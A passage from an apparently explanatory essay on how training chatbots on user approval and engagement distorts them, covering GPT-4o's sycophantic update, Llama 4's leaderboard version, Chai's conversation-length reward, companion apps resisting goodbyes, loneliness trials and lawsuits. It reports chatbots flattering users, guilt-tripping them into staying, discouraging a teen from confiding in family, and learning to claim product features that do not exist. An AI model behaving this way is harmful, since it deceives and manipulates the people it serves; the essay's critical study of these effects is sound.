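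The version OpenAI restored was from March, and employees called it GG. OpenAI said it gave "more balanced responses". But Altman had complained on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and according to the Times these included GG. OpenAI didn't go back further because GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding. When a company puts all its improvements into one model, it can't remove the flattery by restoring an older version without also losing the improvements made since.

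### How a new reward weakened an old one

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its second account said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

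A small calculation shows how this can happen. The numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't said what weights it used. Suppose the main reward scores a correction 0.3 points above agreement with a mistaken user. The thumbs reward scores agreement 0.2 points higher, roughly what a 55% preference for agreement would produce. The weights on the two rewards add up to 1, β is 0.1 and the starting model agrees 40% of the time. The formula used earlier for the Great Wall example then gives:

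| Weight on main reward | Weight on thumbs reward | What the thumbs reward favours | Trained chatbot agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 3% of the time |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Neither reply | 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Agreement | 20% |

In the middle row, the thumbs reward is neutral, but agreement still triples because the main reward counts for less. Users' slight preference for agreement then doubles it. The combined reward favours correcting the user in every row, so a developer who checked only which reply scored higher would see nothing wrong.

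It is unclear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs reward. The Times reports that teams at OpenAI traced it to giving too much weight to conversations that users liked. In its published account, OpenAI more cautiously says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It adds that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said at the time that the update had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without the thumbs reward, as Meta's researchers did with hearts. It has not published such a comparison.

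### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before launch:

| Check | Result for the update | Why it didn't stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good | None of the tests used for launch decisions measured sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | High scores | They mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| A/B test | Users liked it | It measured approval and use, which flattery can raise |
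| Expert testers | Slightly "off" | Managers trusted the numbers more |

OpenAI's rules for model behaviour already prohibited sycophancy in ChatGPT, and its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance. But OpenAI hadn't made that work part of its launch process. It could have measured sycophancy, because Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

The launch decision is a clear example of selecting a chatbot for user approval. OpenAI had several candidates and chose one that users liked and came back to. The company has called the decision "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

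### What the count of crises shows

The flattering update was live for only a few days, but complaints about GPT-4o had started earlier and continued for months. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe.

OpenAI couldn't tell how common this was. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

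Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. In one case they describe, ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation.

The count shows that conversations of this kind happened repeatedly, and the true number is almost certainly higher, because reporters can't find everyone. But the count isn't a rate, and it doesn't show how many of these people would have become ill anyway. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and some of them would have had a crisis in any given month without it. The count also doesn't distinguish the April update from other versions of GPT-4o.

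A larger collection has the same weaknesses. The Human Line Project, a support group, has compiled 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most involving GPT-4o, according to *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima. GPT-4o was the default model of the most popular chatbot for much of the period, which makes its share of the cases less telling.

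After August 2025, OpenAI's safety team analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. Another 0.15%, or 1.2 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures measure how many distressed people use ChatGPT, not how many it harms.

A comparison between versions would be better evidence. OpenAI's A/B test had already assigned users to HH at random, so the company could in principle have checked whether those users showed more signs of distress than others. But A/B tests are much better at detecting changes in what most users like than serious harm to a few, and this one might have been too small. At a rate of 0.07%, a group of 100,000 people would include only about 70 with signs of psychosis or mania, so a modest increase would be hard to distinguish from chance.

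### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and more willing to challenge delusions. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект починає сперечатися з людьми* (2026) reports that sycophantic replies in OpenAI's own targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. OpenAI also measured a drop in excessive agreement of 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Outside psychiatrists who compared the two models found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems.

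Many users were angry that OpenAI had immediately cut off access to GPT-4o, and Platformer, a technology newsletter, described a major backlash. People said that GPT-5 was cold and that they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

Some of these users probably missed being flattered. Others said they needed time to move their creative work to another model. One man credited GPT-4o with talking him out of suicide and encouraging him to repair his relationship with his parents. Users' loyalty and daily visits don't show whether the chatbot was good for them. In October, Altman said that some users loved the model and that it "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want".

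The backlash also shows that a company can't simply train the flattery out and expect users to accept the result, because someone who has spent a year with an agreeable chatbot will judge the next one against it. OpenAI faced this problem because it had itself created a chatbot whose flattery was popular but harmful.

### A usage target and a memo

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees who could read OpenAI's internal messages. He wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

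In early December, Altman declared a "code red" in response to competition from Google. He told employees to pause side projects, including the video generator Sora, for eight weeks and to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues interpret this as a call for more training on one-click feedback. They report that Altman thought the company had dealt with the method's worst effects and could now benefit from the increase in use. The memo's published phrases don't support Tangermann's stronger claim, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, that OpenAI was pursuing engagement even at the cost of more sycophancy. "Better use" could include giving less weight to votes that reward flattery, or checking whether users were still satisfied a month later.

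These messages are the best evidence so far for the prediction that competition will strengthen the distortion. When OpenAI felt threatened, its leaders turned to users' reactions, even though those reactions had contributed to its most embarrassing failure eight months earlier. But the messages show pressure on the company, while the prediction is about how chatbots behave. Two months after the memo, *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reported that GPT-4o still had the highest sycophancy score of all the company's models, including the newer ones.

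### GPT-4o's retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help its admirers wanted. Feedback from those admirers had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so their preferences continued to influence ChatGPT.

People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI had also found it difficult to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm, a reason the announcement didn't mention. The 0.1% figure understates how many people liked the model, because only subscribers paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a menu for every new chat. Even so, it may have represented hundreds of thousands of people.

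More than 20,000 people signed petitions against GPT-4o's retirement. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes attempts to recreate the model. Software developers could still use the original through OpenAI's developer service, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

In June 2026, a group of state attorneys general demanded documents from OpenAI (Moon, *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*, 2026). Eight states sued in October, alleging that the company had engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). California sued in November over OpenAI's safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). Any internal documents that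 the cases make public could settle some of the points on which OpenAI and its employees disagree.

### A public election for chatbots

Altman's December memo also said that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". LM Arena runs Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one or declare a tie. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used data from the site, as did Wen and colleagues. The site began in 2023 and became the industry's best-known ranking, so a high place on it is valuable publicity.

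LM Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which accounts for the strength of each chatbot's opponents so that those that mostly faced strong ones aren't penalized. It can also rank two chatbots that have never met. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it predicts that A would beat C. A chatbot with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes against its rival, ignoring ties, and one with a 17-point lead should win about 52%.

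The voters cannot tell which company made an answer, which removes one source of bias. But most vote within moments of reading, about as quickly as users who give thumbs ratings. A company that tunes a model to win these votes is therefore optimising for the same kind of approval.

### The Llama 4 that the public didn't get

Meta released the model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Its launch announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes (Willison, in *Llama 4*), advertised that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LM Arena, enough for second place. That version was different from the one that anyone could download.

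After users became suspicious, LM Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests. It said Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the published answers were consistently long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LM Arena then tested the downloadable version, which came 32nd.

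Scores on the leaderboard were close together, so a modest change in votes could produce a large difference in rank. Presentation explains some of the difference. When LM Arena's "style control" setting adjusted the scores for features such as length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second to fifth. The setting can't adjust for some things that please voters, such as a chatty tone, so the rest of the gap might reflect better answers or a more appealing manner.

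This partly supports the prediction that effort will move from substance to display. The experimental version's answers relied heavily on display, which won votes. But nobody has shown that they were less accurate than the downloadable version's answers, so it remains unproven that display came at the expense of substance.

heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Meta didn't hide the name "Experimental" and that LM Arena's rules didn't forbid customised models. Asked about the version, Meta said it experimented with many kinds. It firmly denied training its models on questions from other tests.

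More damagingly, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used "different models for different benchmarks to give better results" (quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*). LeCun was senior enough to know, but he had played almost no part in Meta's language models since the first Llama, and he was leaving after disagreements with the company. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg was so upset that he sidelined Meta's whole generative AI organisation, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. If so, using a special version to win votes hurt the team far more than a lower ranking would have.

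### Testing many versions and publishing one

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue that Llama 4 was part of a wider problem. They examined records of about two million contests and found that some companies had privately tested many versions of their models on the site. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before Llama 4's release, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. They found no private tests by academic laboratories.

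Private testing gives a company an advantage even if all its versions are equally good, because every score is partly luck. If a company enters 27 identical copies of a model, and each score has a margin of error of 20 points either way, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Publishing only that score makes the model look better than it is.

Singh and colleagues tried this by secretly entering two identical copies of a model called Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model that had both done well in internal tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

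LMArena rejected much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the two identical copies had scored within each other's margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection that a company allowed to publish only its better score can benefit from noise.

LM Arena's stronger reply is that the advantage is small and temporary, because a published model keeps collecting votes and new votes gradually cancel out a lucky start. LM Arena calculated that testing 50 versions would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and less later on. Singh and colleagues had suggested a much larger gain, but their paper gives conflicting figures of about 100 points for 10 versions and about 50 points for 20. Testing more versions can't produce a smaller gain under the same assumptions. LM Arena also objects that the simulation's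 result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. LM Arena has the better argument about how large the effect of luck is.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues call private testing an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. LM Arena says that it published its rules in March 2024 and that any developer may test as many versions as the site can handle. But it promised to state explicitly that everyone may test several versions, which suggests that the rules hadn't been clear enough. It also said that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LM Arena was defending its own product.

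Willison was disappointed that LM Arena's first response avoided the question of incentives. If a company can test dozens of versions and quietly discard all but the winner, it has a strong reason to make models for the contest. LM Arena answers that helping companies find their best models is "a good thing". This is reasonable if voters choose the answers that are best for them, but if they partly choose flattery or attractive formatting, a company that tests more versions will find the one that best exploits those preferences. New votes won't correct that, because the new voters will have the same preferences.

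An experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests that such gains can be specialised. They trained a model on three mixtures of data, in which 0%, 30% or 70% came from the site. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts like those that visitors submit, the model won 23.5% of its contests when trained with none of the site's data and 49.9% when trained with 70%. But the extra data did little for its performance on other tasks. LM Arena points out that a language model judged the ArenaHard contests, so they don't measure how people would vote. Companies whose models appear often on the site also receive more of its data, and Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth.

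## What happens when a chatbot is tuned to keep people talking?

A company can tune a chatbot on users' opinions, recorded as votes or thumbs-up ratings, or on their behavior, such as whether they answer its last message or open the app again the next day. OpenAI used return visits to help choose between finished versions of GPT-4o. Chai Research, a small company with a companion app, had already gone further by scoring individual replies on whether the conversation continued, and it published the method.

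### Conversation length as a reward

On Chai, users talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned an open language model, GPT-J, on novels because fine-tuning it on ordinary dialogue had made it dull. They then trained a much smaller reward model on records of users' conversations. One version counted a reply as a success if the user sent at least two more messages. Another counted it as a failure if the user pressed the button for a different reply.

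The language model didn't change after that. For each message, it wrote four replies, and the app sent the one with the highest score. The method was cheap because Chai didn't have to pay anyone to rate replies, and the reward model improved steadily with more data. When the reward model was trained on 24 million examples, conversations became about 50% longer. The paper's abstract says up to 70%, but the largest gain in its results is 54%, part of which came from switching to a different underlying chatbot.

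In the most useful experiment, the team followed new users for 30 days and compared three reward models with having none:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. People seem to have come back more for replies they were happy with than for replies that kept them typing. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between the first two rows is unlikely to be due to chance. The figures are relative changes, so if 10 in 100 new users would have been active on day 30 anyway, a 30% rise makes it 13.

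Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk for longer when they enjoy themselves. They didn't measure whether anyone was better off, and the paper is rough, with an X where several numbers should be. But it shows how easily a company can use attention as a training signal.

### Companions that won't say goodbye

A conversation may last longer because it is better, but that is harder to believe when the user has just said they want to stop. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines that moment. The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply tried to keep the user from leaving, for example with guilt or a hint of something interesting to come.

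| App | Manipulative answers to a goodbye | Showed advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The average for the first five was 37.4%. Flourish, which promotes well-being and is run as a public benefit corporation, never did it. Simulated users sent the messages that the abstract calls "real farewells", and a companion might answer differently after months with the same person.

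The audit also can't show that anyone planned these answers. A model trained on fiction may write clingy goodbyes because characters in dramas do. Chai had published a method for maximising engagement, yet it had the lowest rate of such answers of the five.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave a randomly chosen reply, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the same exchanges, except that the neutral goodbye was plainer, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

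| Companion's answer | Average time people stayed | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 70 |

Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" answer, and anger explained why people wrote more after all five answers. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. When the team repeated the curiosity test with 1,160 people, those who got the "one more thing" answer were more curious than the others but expected no more enjoyment from continuing. The team also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative answer. In three-quarters of them, the person said again that they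 wanted to go. Many were polite, even after the chatbot described grabbing their arm, though one asked, "Are you threatening me?"

The extra time was about a minute, in a paid study where the researchers had told people when to say goodbye. The researchers did not check whether participants would have come back the next day. Even so, this result is the clearest experimental support for the prediction that use can rise without benefiting users.

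The last column of the table is the more worrying one. Customers would punish the crude kinds of manipulation, but the curiosity hook held people longest without making them any more likely to leave the app. An A/B test that measured minutes would favour that hook, and one that measured retention might too.

### The OpenAI and MIT studies

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied what happens over a longer period, mainly with ChatGPT's voice mode. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed two groups of ChatGPT users in November 2024. One group was made up of heavy users, who had each ranked among the 1,000 most active people in voice mode on at least one day. The other was a random sample of users. Of the 4,076 people who answered, 1,743 were heavy users.

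The two groups gave similar answers. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset if its voice or personality changed, but only a minority of either group called it a friend. People chose whether to fill in the survey, so the respondents in each group may not represent others like them.

Software also searched more than three million conversations for emotional cues, such as affection or requests for support. Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users showed these cues rarely or never, but a few showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would hide those few. This pattern fits the prediction that problems will concentrate on certain users, although it doesn't show that ChatGPT treated them differently.

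The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a warmer, more expressive voice. They also gave some people personal questions to discuss, gave others impersonal ones, and let the rest choose their own topics. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

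The type of chatbot people were assigned clearly affected how much they used it. The text group averaged 4.4 minutes a day, the neutral voice group 5.6, and the expressive voice group 6.2. But more use was not associated with worse results in these comparisons. After Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent, both voice groups were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than the text group. People given personal questions ended up slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than those who chose their own topics.

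These differences were small, and the randomisation supports them less than it seems to. The type of chatbot influenced how long people used it, so adjusting for usage time undoes part of the randomisation. More than 60% of the recruits also did not finish, and if people who disliked one version were more likely to quit, the remaining groups were no longer comparable.

On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and socialised slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so either change could have come from the holidays or the time of year.

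The best-known result comes from a different comparison, between heavy and light users of ChatGPT. Those who spent more time with it ended the month lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. Participants chose how much time to spend, and *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, by MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, says these correlations are "not causal".

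### Why heavy users may be lonelier

Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start of the trial, but that can't account for what happened to them afterwards. Suppose a man's flatmate moves out in the second week. He feels lonelier, sees fewer people and talks to ChatGPT more. By the end of the month he is a heavy user who has become lonelier, but the chatbot may not have harmed him and may even have helped.

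The link with dependence is also hard to interpret because people who feel they need a chatbot will naturally spend more time with it, so the two measures partly overlap. The data also fit the explanations that heavy use makes people lonelier, or that loneliness and use each increase the other.

To separate them, researchers have to change how much people use a chatbot, or which kind they use, and measure the effects. Several trials have now done this.

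### Do chatbots make people more or less lonely?

Companion chatbots can relieve loneliness in the short term. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), which the Journal of Consumer Research published in 2026, De Freitas and other researchers had people talk to a companion chatbot every day for a week. Participants were less lonely after each day's chat than before it. This is good evidence of brief relief, which is worth having for someone alone on a bad evening. It is weaker evidence of lasting change, because loneliness also fell over the week among people who had no chatbot. The researchers suspect that the study's daily check-ins felt caring to them.

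Longer trials have found little lasting benefit. One trial assigned 183 people to talk to a companion or play word games every day for 21 days. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion, which is a reason for caution about calling companions addictive by nature.

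A much larger trial varied how strongly the chatbot pursued a relationship with the user. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it sound anything from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. They had 2,028 British adults each talk to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

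After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. People never rated the relationship-seeking versions more helpful overall, and using them made no measurable difference to emotional or social health after a month. Yet people who had used them were sadder when conversations ended and keener to seek AI companionship in future.

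Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less. About 23% of participants showed that pattern, and they estimate one extra case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a distant one, though this estimate is uncertain. The pattern isn't a diagnosis of addiction. The sadness grew over the month mainly because it rose in the last week, when people were about to lose their daily chats, and sadness at such a loss can be healthy.

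A company that relied on first-day votes would greatly overestimate the warm chatbot's lasting appeal. Return visits would also be misleading if people came back out of attachment and got nothing from it. The most appealing version was only moderately warm, so a company that tunes for approval may avoid extreme warmth and still end up with the version that creates the most attachment.

The newest trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. A browser extension blocked 36 services. People who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (by 0.10 standard deviations) and saw others in person more often. Their mood and general well-being didn't measurably improve.

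Most participants had used ChatGPT for work and practical tasks rather than companionship. After giving it up, some said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. So even a chatbot that doesn't act like a friend can replace human contact, because it is easier to ask.

Heavy daily users did not benefit more from stopping than light users did. If time spent were causing the loneliness, heavy users should have benefited more. People with older accounts did benefit more, so habits formed over months may matter more than minutes per day.

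The trial has weaknesses. Participants knew what they had given up, which may have influenced their answers. Also, 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but the adjustment depends on assumptions about why people left.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides longer-term, though not experimental, evidence on companion chatbots. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had kept up intensive or personal use had slightly lower well-being, mostly because they spent less time with other people. But the study measured that time in the same survey as the later chatbot use, so it can't show which came first. Someone who began using a chatbot more after a flatmate moved out would fit the same pattern.

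These results conflict less than they appear to. A conversation can make someone feel better for an evening, and regularly having such conversations can slightly reduce how often they see friends. None of the trials found that ordinary use causes large harm on average, but they can't rule out serious harm to a few people, which is what most of the lawsuits are about.

### What the lawsuits allege

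By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported. Adam Raine's parents filed one of them after their son, a California teenager, died by suicide that April. He had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork. It had sometimes suggested that he call a crisis line, but had also discouraged him from telling his family how he felt.

After the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, and it later said it had made them more reliable. The admission concerned the safeguards, not the cause of their son's death. But it matters for any company that rewards conversation length, because the reward favours the conversations in which these safeguards worked worst.

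The number of cases has grown. Tech Policy Press, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), counted more than a dozen private suits. Florida sued in June 2026, followed in October by the eight states whose claims about agreeable and engaging design are discussed above. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

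Character.AI faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used its chatbots. The company, once valued at over $1 billion, announced bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December, a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The bankruptcy does not establish whether the chatbots contributed to any of the deaths.

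The sale also raised the question of who should own years of intimate conversations. TechSpot reported in November that 42 attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. When Character.AI announced the auction result, it said user data would move with the service, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

The claims about harm in these suits are allegations until a court rules on them or a company admits them. To show that engagement design injured someone, a plaintiff would need evidence that the company tuned for engagement, that the tuning changed what the chatbot wrote, and that those replies contributed to the injury. The public evidence is strongest on the first point. OpenAI openly tracks whether users return and describes its aim as "healthy engagement".

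Gretchen Krueger, who used to work on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She was describing concerns she had in about 2020, when Replika was using OpenAI's technology. Some of her colleagues disagreed with her.

The last point is the hardest, and the trials provide little evidence on it. The OpenAI and MIT studies excluded anyone who reported being under 18. No trial could ethically expose a suicidal teenager to a chatbot suspected of making things worse, so courts will have to rely heavily on the records of individual conversations.

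### How advertising rewards time spent

A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in the same amount whether they chat for ten minutes a day or three hours. Longer conversations cost the company more, because every reply uses computing power. A company funded by subscriptions therefore wants people to renew, but has no direct reason to keep them talking once they've decided to renew. If a company sells advertising, every extra message gives it another chance to show an ad.

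Chai's 30-day experiment shows how this could change which chatbot a company prefers. If remaining users all have the same number of conversations, multiplying retention by conversation length gives a rough measure of how much advertising the company could show. This measure rises by 39% with the reward model that predicts whether users continue, and by 29% with the one that predicts whether they ask for another reply. An advertising business choosing between those two would take the first, while a subscription business would take the second because it keeps twice as many extra users. Both would prefer the combined version to either one, so the two businesses don't always favor different chatbots.

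An app funded by advertising also earns more when users delay saying goodbye, while a subscription app earns nothing directly from the extra time. Suppose an app shows an advertisement every ten minutes and earns one cent for each. If the curiosity hook added an average of 82 seconds to a million goodbyes a day, as it did to goodbyes in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the app would gain nearly 23,000 hours of use and about $1,370 a day, or half a million dollars a year.

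Subscriptions still give a company a reason to encourage attachment, since someone who can't bear to lose a companion will keep paying for it. Replika and Character.AI showed no advertisements when De Freitas and colleagues tested them, but both sold paid extras and responded manipulatively to more than a quarter of goodbyes. The two apps with the highest rates carried advertising, but Chai also carried it and had a lower rate than Replika or Character.AI. Six apps are too few to separate the effect of advertising from that of their other differences.

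## What reduces the distortion, and at what cost?

Whatever its business model, a company decides whose reactions to count, when to collect them and what can outweigh them. Constitutions settle similar questions for officials by setting how long they serve, what the public can see and which decisions voters don't control.

### Longer terms and later ratings

When Argentina returned to democracy in 1983, voters elected all 254 members of the lower house at once. A lottery then gave half of them two-year terms and the rest four-year terms, so that staggered elections could restart. The Senate held a similar lottery in 2001 for terms of two, four or six years. *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians* (Dal Bó and Rossi, 2011) used both lotteries to test whether job security makes legislators work harder or slack off.

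Legislators with longer terms worked harder, scoring 0.21 standard deviations higher on an index of legislative effort in the House and 0.46 higher in the Senate. J-PAL's *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina* reports that House members with four-year terms attended 57% of committee meetings, compared with 51% for those with shorter terms, and got almost twice as many bills passed.

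The timing doesn't fit the obvious explanation that members with short terms were busy campaigning. Senators with six-year terms did more than those with four-year terms during their first two years, when neither group was campaigning. In the House, the gap didn't widen in the second year, when members with two-year terms were campaigning. Longer terms also made more difference to members in competitive seats, who could least count on staying. Dal Bó and Rossi conclude that legislators put less effort into slow projects when they may leave office before the projects produce results.

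The state senates of Arkansas, Illinois and Texas also assign two-year and four-year terms by lot after redistricting. Titiunik (2016), in *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar*, found that senators with two-year terms abstained more often and introduced fewer bills than those with four-year terms. They also seemed no more responsive to voters, although the usual argument for short terms is that they keep politicians close to voters. Titiunik warns that lengthening everyone's term could have different effects from lengthening only some.

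These studies measure how much legislators worked, not whether they pandered, and chatbots don't slack off. But the explanation still applies to chatbots, because judging something early undervalues benefits that come later.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had chatbots rated later than usual. In their main experiment, a simulated customer needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. In ordinary training, the customer rated the chatbot as soon as the conversation ended. In hindsight training, the customer rated it only after deciding what to buy and learning whether it had the feature.

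The researchers also scored how well the customer did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when a suitable television cost $400 scored 0.8.

Under ordinary training, simulated customers grew more satisfied while their purchases got worse, because the chatbot learned to claim features that the products lacked. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two trained chatbots:

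| | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well the customer did (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' immediate ratings were almost the same. This is direct evidence for the prediction that errors will be worst where users react before learning the result, and it shows that collecting ratings after users learn the result can largely fix those errors.

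The shop made this easy, though, because participants clicked through prewritten answers and learned within minutes whether the product was right. Someone who asks whether to leave her husband won't find out that quickly whether the advice was good. Anderson and colleagues also point out a credit-assignment problem. If her life improves after fifty conversations, it is hard to tell which reply helped.

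Liang and colleagues avoid the wait by having a language model simulate the outcome. They argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead, as long as it ignores what the chatbot told the customer. Leading a customer to expect 8K resolution, for example, doesn't make the simulated customer any more likely to receive an 8K television. But training on an inaccurate simulator would still teach the chatbot to give bad advice. If the simulator wrongly predicted that most people who resign are happier a year later, training would favour telling people to resign.

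The hindsight version's honesty about televisions also carried over only slightly to a separate test of general sycophancy. It scored 0.667, compared with 0.685 for the original model and 0.700 for the ordinary version (lower is better).

### Showing results as well as actions

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) showed that when experts care about their reputations, letting an employer see everything they do can fail to make them behave better.

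In his numerical example, a hospital employs a surgeon who is equally likely to be good or bad. Half of the patients need an operation. A good surgeon always recognises those who do but can only guess about those who don't, while a bad surgeon guesses about everyone. The surgeon doesn't know which type he is.

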